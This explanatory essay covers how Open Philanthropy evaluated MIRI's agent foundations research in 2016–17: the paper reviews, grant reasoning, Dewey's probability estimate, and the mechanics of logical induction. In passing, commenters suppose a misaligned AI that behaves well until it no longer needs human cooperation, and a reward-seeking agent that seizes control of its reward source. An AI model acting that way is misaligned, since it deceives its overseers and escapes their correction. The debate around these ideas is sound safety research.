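Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described the two groups' different jobs in an email that Soares later published. The outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much it would help with AI risk to get more results like them.

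The review form suggested that reviewers describe difficulty by who could make similar progress and how long it would take, so that their answers could be compared. A reviewer might write that a graduate student could do it in a month, or that only a few people in the field could do it in six months. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then spent a day discussing the reviews, and also drew on Dewey's 100 hours of study.

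The design had some weaknesses. All five results concerned logical uncertainty or reflection, so the reviewers saw none of MIRI's work on decision theory. As MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant, all four advisers had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed different problems, closer to current machine learning. Because they had already chosen other problems, they were likely to find MIRI's less important, though that doesn't make their judgement wrong.

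### What the reviewers concluded

Overall, both groups thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy estimated that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced all the reviewed work in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been much more productive.

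The comparison with a student covers only the five results, not everything MIRI had done, and MIRI had picked those five partly to show what newer staff could do. The estimate is still unflattering, since MIRI considered these results among its best from the period.

The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers as a group strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if someone built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning (training neural networks with many layers).

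Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. He had also worked with MIRI, so his optimism might equally reflect an existing interest in the subject.

### A paper that impressed its reviewer

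In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), Open Philanthropy released nine reviews of the three completed papers. The most favourable was of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

Their problem arises when a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorem prevents the program from proving that its own logic is reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar's solution was to have each version rely on slightly stronger assumptions than the next. The assumptions are that certain enormous infinite sets exist. If a version that assumes *n* of these sets can prove a statement, a version that assumes *n* + 1 can accept the statement as true. A program can then approve a successor, which can approve another, for as many rounds as the original assumptions allow. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software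 that produces the necessary proofs in HOL, a logic that existing proof checkers use.

The outside reviewer thought about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone and knew of nobody who had previously built a tower of any desired height in a general-purpose logic. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and the reviewer wanted them to do that in their next project.

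The two advisers who read the paper were less interested. One thought it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems, and thought that if the systems did prove theorems, there would probably be easier ways around Gödel's obstacle.

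Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that cannot work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He also said that MIRI wanted to encourage specialists in program verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, not to build AI out of theorem provers. The outside review supports this more modest goal, because a specialist had taken the work seriously, but it does little to answer the adviser's doubt about whether AI developers would ever use such tools.

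### Two papers that did not

*Inductive Coherence* starts from questions such as whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who had not calculated the digit would put the chance at about 1/10. Garrabrant and his colleagues defined some properties that such estimates should have and described an algorithm whose estimates come to have them as it runs for longer.

One outside reviewer saw no reason why these were the right properties. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and someone who had to stop it early would probably be unable to tell how close its estimate was to the final one. The reviewer had glanced at a few other MIRI papers and had a similar reaction: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer asked readers to give this opinion very little weight, and was enthusiastic about the general area. The other outside reviewer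 was "not extremely impressed" and wanted a concrete example in which the new algorithm did better than earlier ones.

Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about the algorithm's speed, because MIRI was trying to extend theories of ideal reasoning that no computer could carry out, and even a very slow algorithm was progress by comparison. But an adviser had argued that the slowness was also a safety problem. The algorithm's guarantees allow it to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. A system that has to act before then could be dangerous.

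The other paper on logical uncertainty had the worst reception. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor wanted a method that learns which of many forecasters to trust when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer wrote that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student should be able to derive the main results in "a day or two". The second thought an expert could reproduce them in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also found gaps in the published proof and said its validity could not be established, though the proof could probably be repaired.

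Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Soares also agreed with nearly everything in the harsher estimate of difficulty. The reviewer who found the gaps had asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares showed that the reviewer had missed an example in the paper where this method fails. In the example, questions come in runs, and one coin toss decides every answer in a run. Each run is much longer than everything before it, and its answers stay hidden until it ends. After a run of heads, the forecaster who always says "heads" has the best record, so the method becomes almost certain that the next run will be heads too, even though a new toss decides it.

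In April, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) called the two papers "perhaps our most significant results from the past year". One paper dealt with respecting logical connections between statements and the other with learning from patterns in past answers, but the simple methods for doing each did not combine. Soares thought the papers were more interesting together than apart, and had told Beckstead before the review that he counted them as a single result. The review form linked to MIRI's explanation but still had reviewers assess one paper at a time.

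The review's clearest flaw was probably that it judged the two papers separately. MIRI said that they had led directly to logical induction, so this may have hidden their main contribution. MIRI accepted that it might also have explained the papers badly, and it considered the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable.

### What MIRI had predicted

Beckstead had asked Soares to forecast the reviews in advance. For the outside reviewers, Soares gave the following probabilities, with a warning that he had not thought about them very hard:

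| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favourable review |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed opinions, including the advisers' |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two mostly negative reviews |

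If each figure is the chance that a single reviewer would give a good review, Soares expected about 1.2 good reviews out of seven (0.10 + 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.16). That total looks about right. But he gave the paper that did best only a 10 percent chance of a good review, and he had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

Before the review, Yudkowsky had argued that difficulty might be the wrong thing to look for. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and he expected a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought that where MIRI's mathematics looked hard, its researchers were still struggling to understand the subject.

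Yudkowsky's example was an AI's off switch. Many people joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone used it. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky thought it was a lot of progress because anyone who knew about it would see that there was an unsolved problem. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a result just because a student could have proved it in two days, but it doesn't help a funder tell which simple results matter.

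### What an unfavourable review was worth

Open Philanthropy understood MIRI to be predicting that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let G mean that MIRI made substantial progress, and U that a review is unfavourable. Then

P(G | U) = P(U | G) × P(G) / [P(U | G) × P(G) + P(U | not G) × P(not G)]

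Here P(G) is the probability of progress before reading the review, and P(G | U) is the probability after reading that it is unfavourable. P(U | G) is the chance of an unfavourable review if there was progress, and P(U | not G) is the chance if there was none. An unfavourable review is strong evidence against progress only if it is much more likely without progress than with it.

The table below uses invented numbers for a funder who starts at 50 percent:

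| View of the reviewers | P(U \| G) | P(U \| not G) | Chance of progress after an unfavourable review | After a favourable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They usually recognise progress | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| They usually miss it | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| They cannot tell | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

If MIRI's prediction is correct, the funder belongs in one of the lower rows and should barely change its mind. Several bad reviews would add up if they were independent. In the middle row, four would reduce the probability from 50 to about 38 percent. But if all four reviewers had the same gap in their background, the funder would learn little from the reviews after the first.

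Soares's percentages cannot go straight into the formula, because he gave the overall chance of each kind of review, not the chance if MIRI had made progress. The two are almost the same if he was nearly certain that it had. He gave a 92 percent chance that a reviewer would not call the paper on delays good. Even if such a review were certain without progress, it could lower a 50 percent probability of progress only to 48 percent.

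A favourable review could then be much stronger evidence than an unfavourable one. Suppose a reviewer has an 8 percent chance of liking the paper if there was progress and a 1 percent chance if there was not. One good review would raise the probability of progress from 50 to 89 percent. So MIRI could discount bad reviews and cite good ones without contradicting itself, but only if it had reason to think that good reviews were much rarer for work that made no progress. If reviewers could not tell whether there was progress, their praise would not be evidence of it either.

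### Why a funder might not accept the prediction

The prediction's success does not show that MIRI was right about the reason for the lukewarm reception. Soares based his forecast for *Inductive Coherence* partly on earlier reviews from an AI conference, which gave him good grounds for it. A group whose work was weak could have read the same reviews and made the same forecast. Any applicant could also make the same excuse, so a funder who always accepted it would learn nothing from unfavourable reviews.

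The reviewers also gave reasons that Open Philanthropy could consider separately from their verdicts. The objections that a proof has a gap, or that an algorithm gives no useful guarantee about what it will do in a limited time, don't depend on knowing why MIRI cares about logical uncertainty. Soares accepted many of these points and mainly disputed their implications. But his coin example shows that at least one reviewer needed more time with the paper.

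Open Philanthropy also relied on people who had done more than read a paper once. Dewey had many conversations with MIRI's staff and still wasn't convinced, and the advisers discussed the agenda at length. MIRI could answer that even this was too little, but each such answer makes its claim harder to test. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, apart from the long conversations it was already having.

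Even a funder who fully accepted the prediction would have no reason to give more, because ignoring the reviews would leave its earlier beliefs unchanged. If it had put the chance of substantial progress at 10 percent, it should keep that estimate, and it would need other evidence to justify a large grant.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. Instead it recommended $500,000, roughly a quarter of what MIRI expected to spend in 2016. Good Ventures, the foundation that supported Open Philanthropy, lists the grant as general support in its grant record, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), so MIRI did not have to spend it on a particular project.

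The research counted in favor of the grant mainly because the reviewers might be wrong or MIRI might improve. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might rate more highly. But Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would add value there, because MIRI might have less of an advantage in work that overlapped more with standard machine-learning research. Open Philanthropy was also concerned that MIRI's staff, apart from Taylor, had very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

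Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people want. MIRI had written about it in depth since at least 2001, when few others paid it much attention. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to bring more people into AI safety. And it wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review, though it said this would not justify the full amount.

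Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and feared that MIRI could do more harm of this kind.

Open Philanthropy thought these considerations could support a grant of anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure that it felt would most accurately signal its attitude. The amount was similar to what it expected to offer academics towards the top of the field, but it said this did not mean that MIRI's research alone was as valuable as theirs. It later added that it had made few other grants in AI safety at the time, so a larger one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

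It said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, and planned a more thorough reassessment after two. To continue then, it would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, in a form that was easier to evaluate
- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- some new benefit of another kind.

The first condition was a practical answer to MIRI's prediction. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the work for a while without being able to judge it, but expected MIRI to make it easier to judge. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2017, before the planned reassessment, largely because an outside machine-learning researcher had been very positive about logical induction.

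## Putting a probability on the research being useful

Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviewers judged individual papers, but a funder also has to decide how likely the whole research programme is to help. In 2017 Daniel Dewey published an estimate that HRAD research, if it reached a high level of maturity, would have about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping AI researchers build aligned systems.

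Dewey had shown an earlier version to colleagues, advisers and MIRI's staff. They disagreed with various parts of it, and sometimes with each other, so he thought it very likely that he had got something wrong. He published it anyway to give others a clear statement to argue with. His figures are therefore rough, and two have question marks after them, but readers can still see from them which of his doubts mattered most.

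### Whether the theory would fit real systems

Dewey started with a 25 percent chance that HRAD would be applicable, meaning that designers could productively use its description of reasoning on an advanced AI system. He found no case of anyone using such a description on a real system, and he understood from researchers that relating the best current systems to one would be extremely difficult. People who had tried to describe machine-learning methods this way had generally learned less from it than from other theory and from experiments.

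He expected that if HRAD would apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should already apply to existing systems, especially if advanced AI resembled them. In the comments on his post, he suggested trying this with AlphaGo. AlphaGo cannot calculate every possible continuation of a game, so it has to estimate the result of a calculation it cannot finish, which is a case of logical uncertainty. Perhaps HRAD could explain how the program might fail.

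Much of the 25 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the AI of 2017, and Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about that. One reader was more hopeful, expecting a finished theory to be general enough to give some insight into any early advanced system, much as the mathematics of cause and effect gives "a little" insight into neural networks. However, Dewey was trying to estimate the chance that the research would help significantly, which is a higher bar.

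### How much the missing advocates should count

Dewey lowered his estimate to about 20 percent because HRAD had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. For this estimate, he assumed that HRAD matured and that people did relatively little other alignment research.

The change was small. A probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3, and 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. If both figures were for the same claim, Dewey would have been treating the lack of advocates as only a third more likely if HRAD was unhelpful than if it was helpful. The claims differ slightly, so this is only a rough guide, but the lack of advocates was clearly not decisive for him.

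He took their absence as evidence that HRAD was less likely to be good basic science, because he expected a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognise good basic science even if it was not in their usual style. He also took it as evidence that HRAD was less likely to apply to systems like the ones researchers were building, because he thought they would have been much more interested if it did.

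The obvious alternative explanation is that MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar way. Dewey accepted that this explained some of the indifference, but he had three reasons to doubt that it explained all of it:

- The 2016 reviewers generally described the papers' questions and purposes accurately, and some were impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. He would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews if they had been reacting to MIRI's style.
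- Open Philanthropy's technical advisers knew the subject well, cared about alignment and had discussed it with him at length. Their opinion was probably his most important piece of evidence.
- Other ideas that MIRI had promoted were doing well. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, were publishing on how to specify human values and how to make an AI accept correction.

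The last reason works as a comparison because the same organisation had promoted both kinds of research. The comparison is imperfect, though, since work on learning human values was closer to ordinary machine learning and so easier for academics to take up.

Dewey also described a case in which he thought a lack of advocates was misleading. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers supported it. He based this opinion mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, partly on the absence of good objections, and a little on his own assessment. He concluded that most philosophers had overlooked good work because of social dynamics and poor communication.

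Dewey thought it was plausible in principle that AI researchers could make the same mistake as the philosophers, but he did not excuse HRAD on those grounds. The few philosophers who had looked closely at the decision theory work were favourable, and most of the indifferent ones hadn't looked, whereas the advisers had looked closely at HRAD and were still unconvinced. Giving more weight to people who have looked closely is a sensible way to tell neglected work from weak work, provided they are not all inclined towards the same answer.

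Dai argued that the four advisers might have been inclined to be critical of HRAD research, since all of them either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. He also noticed that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly likely critics, such as HRAD researchers, when it investigated a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four advisers worked. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better. Dai answered by listing people who wrote on MIRI's research forum, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. They would have been better informed than most reviewers, though they had also chosen to work on the subject.

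Another reader thought Dewey could learn very little from AI researchers' reaction, because most of them had never come across the problems. Philosophers already had a field of decision theory, so they had more chance to notice MIRI's contribution. This objection weakens the evidence from AI researchers as a whole, but not the evidence from the advisers.

Dewey was not sure how many advocates would change his mind, and said it would depend on who they were and why they were interested. Later that year Open Philanthropy found a strong advocate. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy as saying that a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field had given logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical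 work. But it presented the review as evidence of technical quality, and a researcher can think highly of a result without expecting it to help anyone build a safe AI.

### Why the alternatives brought the figure down to 10 percent

Dewey then considered what HRAD would add if people also pursued other alignment research. He was about 75 percent confident that other research looked more promising, mainly an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", which trains systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Such a system would also check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or an action might do serious harm.

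Dewey did not think the system would have to imitate human judgement perfectly. He quoted Christiano's argument that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system with a slightly wrong idea of human preferences would probably still ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and could then correct its other mistakes. Dewey also expected that if a lack of basic theory caused problems, some would show up in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers could then go back to the theory. He acknowledged that this would not reveal every danger, because some failures might appear only in a very capable system.

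This comparison reduced his estimate from 20 to about 10 percent, the figure he considered relevant to a funding decision. He did not calculate this by multiplying 20 percent by the 25 percent chance that the other research was not better. That would have given 5 percent, assuming that the two were independent and that HRAD was useless whenever the other research was better.

That figure is probably too low. A less promising approach can still add something, and Dewey thought parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for learning from humans to work reliably. The chances also may not be independent. HRAD is more likely to apply if advanced AI looks unlike current systems, while learning from humans appealed to Dewey partly because it suited current methods. Dewey gave no formula for the 10 percent, but it would follow if HRAD would still be useful in a third of the cases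 where learning from humans was the better approach, since 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.10.

He didn't go much lower because he respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be wrong to give their views as little as a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than his. If someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that MIRI is right, and that a mature HRAD would certainly help in that case, they must put the overall chance that it helps at 5 percent or more.

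Dai thought it was much too early to call Christiano's approach more promising than MIRI's. It had received perhaps a tenth as much online discussion, so critics had had less time to find its problems. Dai raised one himself, asking how an AI whose human overseers forbid it to use some dangerous technique would keep up with AI systems whose owners allow it.

Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and he was already writing code for it. He also expected many of its problems to affect MIRI's approach. For example, AIXI's method of prediction and logical induction can both be unreliable in ways that resemble the failures of machine learning. He thought this was a reason to work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or an agent's reasoning about itself. Dai agreed that the shared difficulties deserved attention, but not that solving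 MIRI's problems would solve Christiano's.

Dewey conceded that HRAD had received more scrutiny, but he found Christiano's reasons for optimism much easier to understand than MIRI's. Dai suspected that Christiano's reasons only seemed simpler because fewer people had forced him to deal with complications. This exchange reflected a large disagreement about whether Christiano's overall approach was feasible. Christiano had put the chance that it could work at about 50 percent, and he understood MIRI's answer to be "obviously not".

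Dai's objection is a good reason to doubt the 75 percent figure, but it has a limited effect on the final estimate. If Dewey had given up on learning from humans, he would only have returned to about 20 percent. To go higher, he would have needed evidence that HRAD applied to real systems.

Another commenter argued that the comparison depended on how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. A single jump might give designers only one chance to get the fundamentals right, which would favour HRAD, whereas a gradual arrival would let them test systems and fix problems as they appeared. A third person pointed out that even in a gradual transition, a badly aligned AI might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need human cooperation. Dewey did not accept that HRAD was the safer choice even if AI arrived suddenly, because he worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would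 leave people more exposed to whatever they had missed.

### The missing chance that the research matures

Dewey's 10 percent applies only if HRAD reaches a high level of maturity, so it is a much less favourable estimate than a 10 percent chance that MIRI will succeed. Dewey did not say how likely HRAD was to mature, or how much a grant would change that likelihood.

A funder needs this missing factor:

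Effect of a grant = increase in the chance that HRAD matures in time × chance that a mature HRAD would help

Suppose a funder accepts Dewey's 10 percent and is considering a grant of $3.75 million. The values in the left-hand column below are invented.

| Increase in the chance of a mature theory | Increase in the chance that HRAD significantly helps | Grant divided by that increase |
|---|---|---|
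| 10 percentage points | 1 in 100 | $375 million |
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 1,000 | $3.75 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 | $37.5 billion |

The right-hand column shows the average cost of one success if a funder could make the same bet many times. Even the cost in the bottom row might be worth paying if significant help with alignment would prevent a global catastrophe. But the three rows differ by a factor of 100, far more than Dewey's 25 percent and 10 percent do. A donor could therefore agree with Dewey about whether the theory would apply and still not know whether the grant was a good one.

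The increase also has to come in time. Dewey asked whether HRAD would help around when someone could first build an advanced AI system, so a theory that matured ten years later would not count.

### From a low probability to a funding recommendation

Despite his doubts, Dewey did not oppose funding MIRI. During its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI listed him among the outsiders who recommended donating to it. In 2017 he wrote that he was excited to support at least some HRAD work, although he preferred other AI safety research, partly because that research was better at bringing people into the field.

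One reason was that Dewey thought AI researchers and other funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment work, so Open Philanthropy's money would have made a real difference if HRAD turned out to be significantly helpful. The other was that, as he understood it, MIRI could expand its research as soon as it had more money. In his experience, this was not generally true of technical AI safety, where making grants had also taken a lot of staff time.

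He then based his level of support on how much research would be needed to find out whether he was wrong. He thought there should be enough to keep gathering evidence about whether HRAD applied to advanced AI, and to give other AI researchers a chance to encounter it and perhaps become advocates. MIRI already seemed about the right size for this, so he was ambivalent about recommending funding for it to expand its HRAD research.

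This is a reasonable way to fund research that no one can yet assess, because the money also pays for information. It works only if the research produces evidence that could change the funder's mind. Dewey had named attempts to apply complete descriptions to existing AI systems as one possible source of such evidence, but he did not suggest making these attempts a condition of support.

One reader wondered whether his judgement of MIRI's size would have been the same if MIRI had been half or twice as large. If so, he was probably endorsing whatever size it happened to be. The reader also thought that even a 10 percent chance of the research being crucial justified employing everyone available. That goes too far, because 10 percent is the chance that a finished theory would help, while an additional researcher only raises the chance that someone finishes it.

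In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the 2016 grant and more than Dewey's ambivalence would suggest. The favourable review of logical induction had eased Open Philanthropy's doubts about the technical quality of MIRI's work, but did much less to answer Dewey's doubts about its applicability.

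### Deep learning and timing in 2026

When Good Ventures made the 2016 grant, the advisers had least hope for MIRI's work if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Halfway through that period, the leading AI systems still use deep learning, so the deep learning part of that condition looks more likely to hold than it did in 2016.

The timing is much less certain, and forecasts still differ by decades. The advisers thought HRAD would fare worst if transformative AI arrives within the next ten years. If it takes several decades, the theory would have time to mature, and AI methods would have time to change.

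Continued progress in deep learning might lower Dewey's starting figure of 25 percent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose HRAD has a 10 percent chance of being applicable if advanced AI resembles current systems and a 50 percent chance if it does not. Someone who thinks there is a 62.5 percent chance of resemblance would arrive at Dewey's 25 percent. If progress in deep learning raised that chance to 90 percent, the figure would fall to 14 percent, before any allowance for missing advocates or better alternatives.

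One critic argues that large language models have shown three assumptions of agent foundations researchers to be wrong: that they could separate a system's way of making decisions from its model of the world, that the decision-making part would be short and understandable, and that it would approach some ideal decision theory as systems became more capable. In a language model, a single network contains both the knowledge and the decision-making, and nobody can simply take out one part and read it.

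Dai, who was sympathetic to MIRI's work, had once asked how it dealt with a similar possibility, that mainstream researchers would succeed by trial and error and make its theory irrelevant. The reply was that there were few paths to a good outcome, and that designing an aligned AI looked slightly more promising than relying on large-scale global coordination. That argument supports trying even if the odds are poor, but it gives no reason to think the theory will apply.

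Some defenders say the theory does not have to match the way a system is built. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, one researcher calls their goal in studying agent foundations "a little atypical". They want to make an abstract model of superintelligent agents and draw conclusions about safety from it. From AIXI, for example, one can conclude that a very intelligent agent pursuing a reward will probably seize control of whatever delivers it. If the argument is sound, it should hold for a neural network as well as for a hand-written program, as long as the network pursues reward with great intelligence. Another defender says researchers could in principle prove things about a system without looking inside it, if it has certain properties.

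This is a good answer to the critic's first two assumptions, since modelling an agent's behaviour does not require the agent's parts to be separate or readable. The answer depends much more on something like the third assumption, because the agent has to behave roughly like the ideal. Studying current language models cannot settle whether far more capable systems will do so. Someone would also have to show that a particular trained network has the properties the proof requires. Dewey's 25 percent was for a theory that designers could productively use, so a warning about reward would count only if it changed what they built.

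## Logical induction as the result shown to funders

Logical induction did more than any other result to improve Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's research. It is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) define what makes such probabilities sensible, describe a program that produces them, and prove that they have many desirable properties.

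MIRI had kept the result confidential during the 2016 review and released it that September. In MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), Soares described someone who watches a community of mathematicians and programmers, waiting for proofs of claims such as "this computer program has a bug in it" and guessing which claims will turn out to be true. Andrew Critch, one of the result's five authors, also presented it to people outside mathematics in 2016 at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism, in a talk posted as *Andrew Critch logical induction progress in AI alignment*.

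### Why the usual standard is too strict

In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but nobody has calculated it. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its conclusion is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Someone who obeyed the rule perfectly would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

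The usual argument for obeying the rule is that anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also win money from anyone who hasn't, so a reasoner would have to know every logical fact to be safe from every possible bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their reasoner be safe from betting strategies that a reasonably fast program could produce.

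### Prices, traders and the criterion

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day *n* means the reasoner gives the statement a 75 percent probability that day.

A slow process proves theorems and adds them to a public list. For example, the list on day *n* might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

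A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at the current prices. It must compute its strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Most statements are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's shares have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each statement true or false in a way that agrees with everything on the list and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the trader's net gain or loss after *n* days, as valued in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

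{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : *n* is any day, and W is any world plausible on day *n* }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader gains without bound while risking only a bounded loss. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share a day:

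| Day | Total paid | Lowest plausible value of the shares | Lowest plausible gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | +$500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its gains have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion. Suppose instead that the price rises to 75 cents on day 11 and 87.5 cents on day 12, halving the remaining gap to $1 each day. The trader gains 25 cents, then 12.5 cents, and never makes more than $5.50 in total, so it profits from the early mistake but does not exploit the market.

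A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can spend $5 on ten of each, and together they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The prices of related statements therefore have to be consistent with each other, even if the statements are never proved.

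### How the algorithm meets the criterion

A program that sets the prices has to satisfy infinitely many traders, and the traders respond to its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. The program works through a list that includes every efficient trader, and lets trader number *k* start trading on day *k*.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that might lose more than the copy's budget.
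3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, which the paper calls a trading firm. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
4. Each day, it looks at the firm's strategy and searches for prices at which the firm would gain almost nothing. On day *n*, the firm's gain is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

The last step works because the orders change smoothly with the price. If a statement is true only when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other would trade at every price. But a smooth strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, extends this argument to many statements at once.

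The firm's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has gained G dollars, the firm has gained at least G/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2 dollars, because the other copies cannot lose more than $2 in total. Since the firm's gain is less than $1, G must be less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. No copy can gain without bound, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The same inequality shows how weak the protection can be. The third trader on the list, with a budget of $2, can gain at most $96, but the limit for the hundredth, with a budget of $1, is about $7.6 × 10³⁰. Any finite limit, however large, satisfies the criterion.

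### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems by supposing that the prices lack some desirable property and then describing a trader that could exploit the mistake.

By the convergence theorem, the price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40. The final prices also obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at zero.

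Another theorem is about recognising patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The statement that it will do so on a particular input is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program for years. The theorem guarantees that, from some point on, the price of the *n*th such statement will be close to $1 by day *n*, however long its proof takes. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

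The prices are also well calibrated in the long run. Of the statements priced at about 80 cents, about 80 percent will be true, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge if the same answer comes up in ever longer runs, as in Soares's coin example. Someone who gives each statement a 50 percent probability may be doing as well as possible, even though most of the statements so far could have had the same answer.

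The theorem on self-trust is roughly

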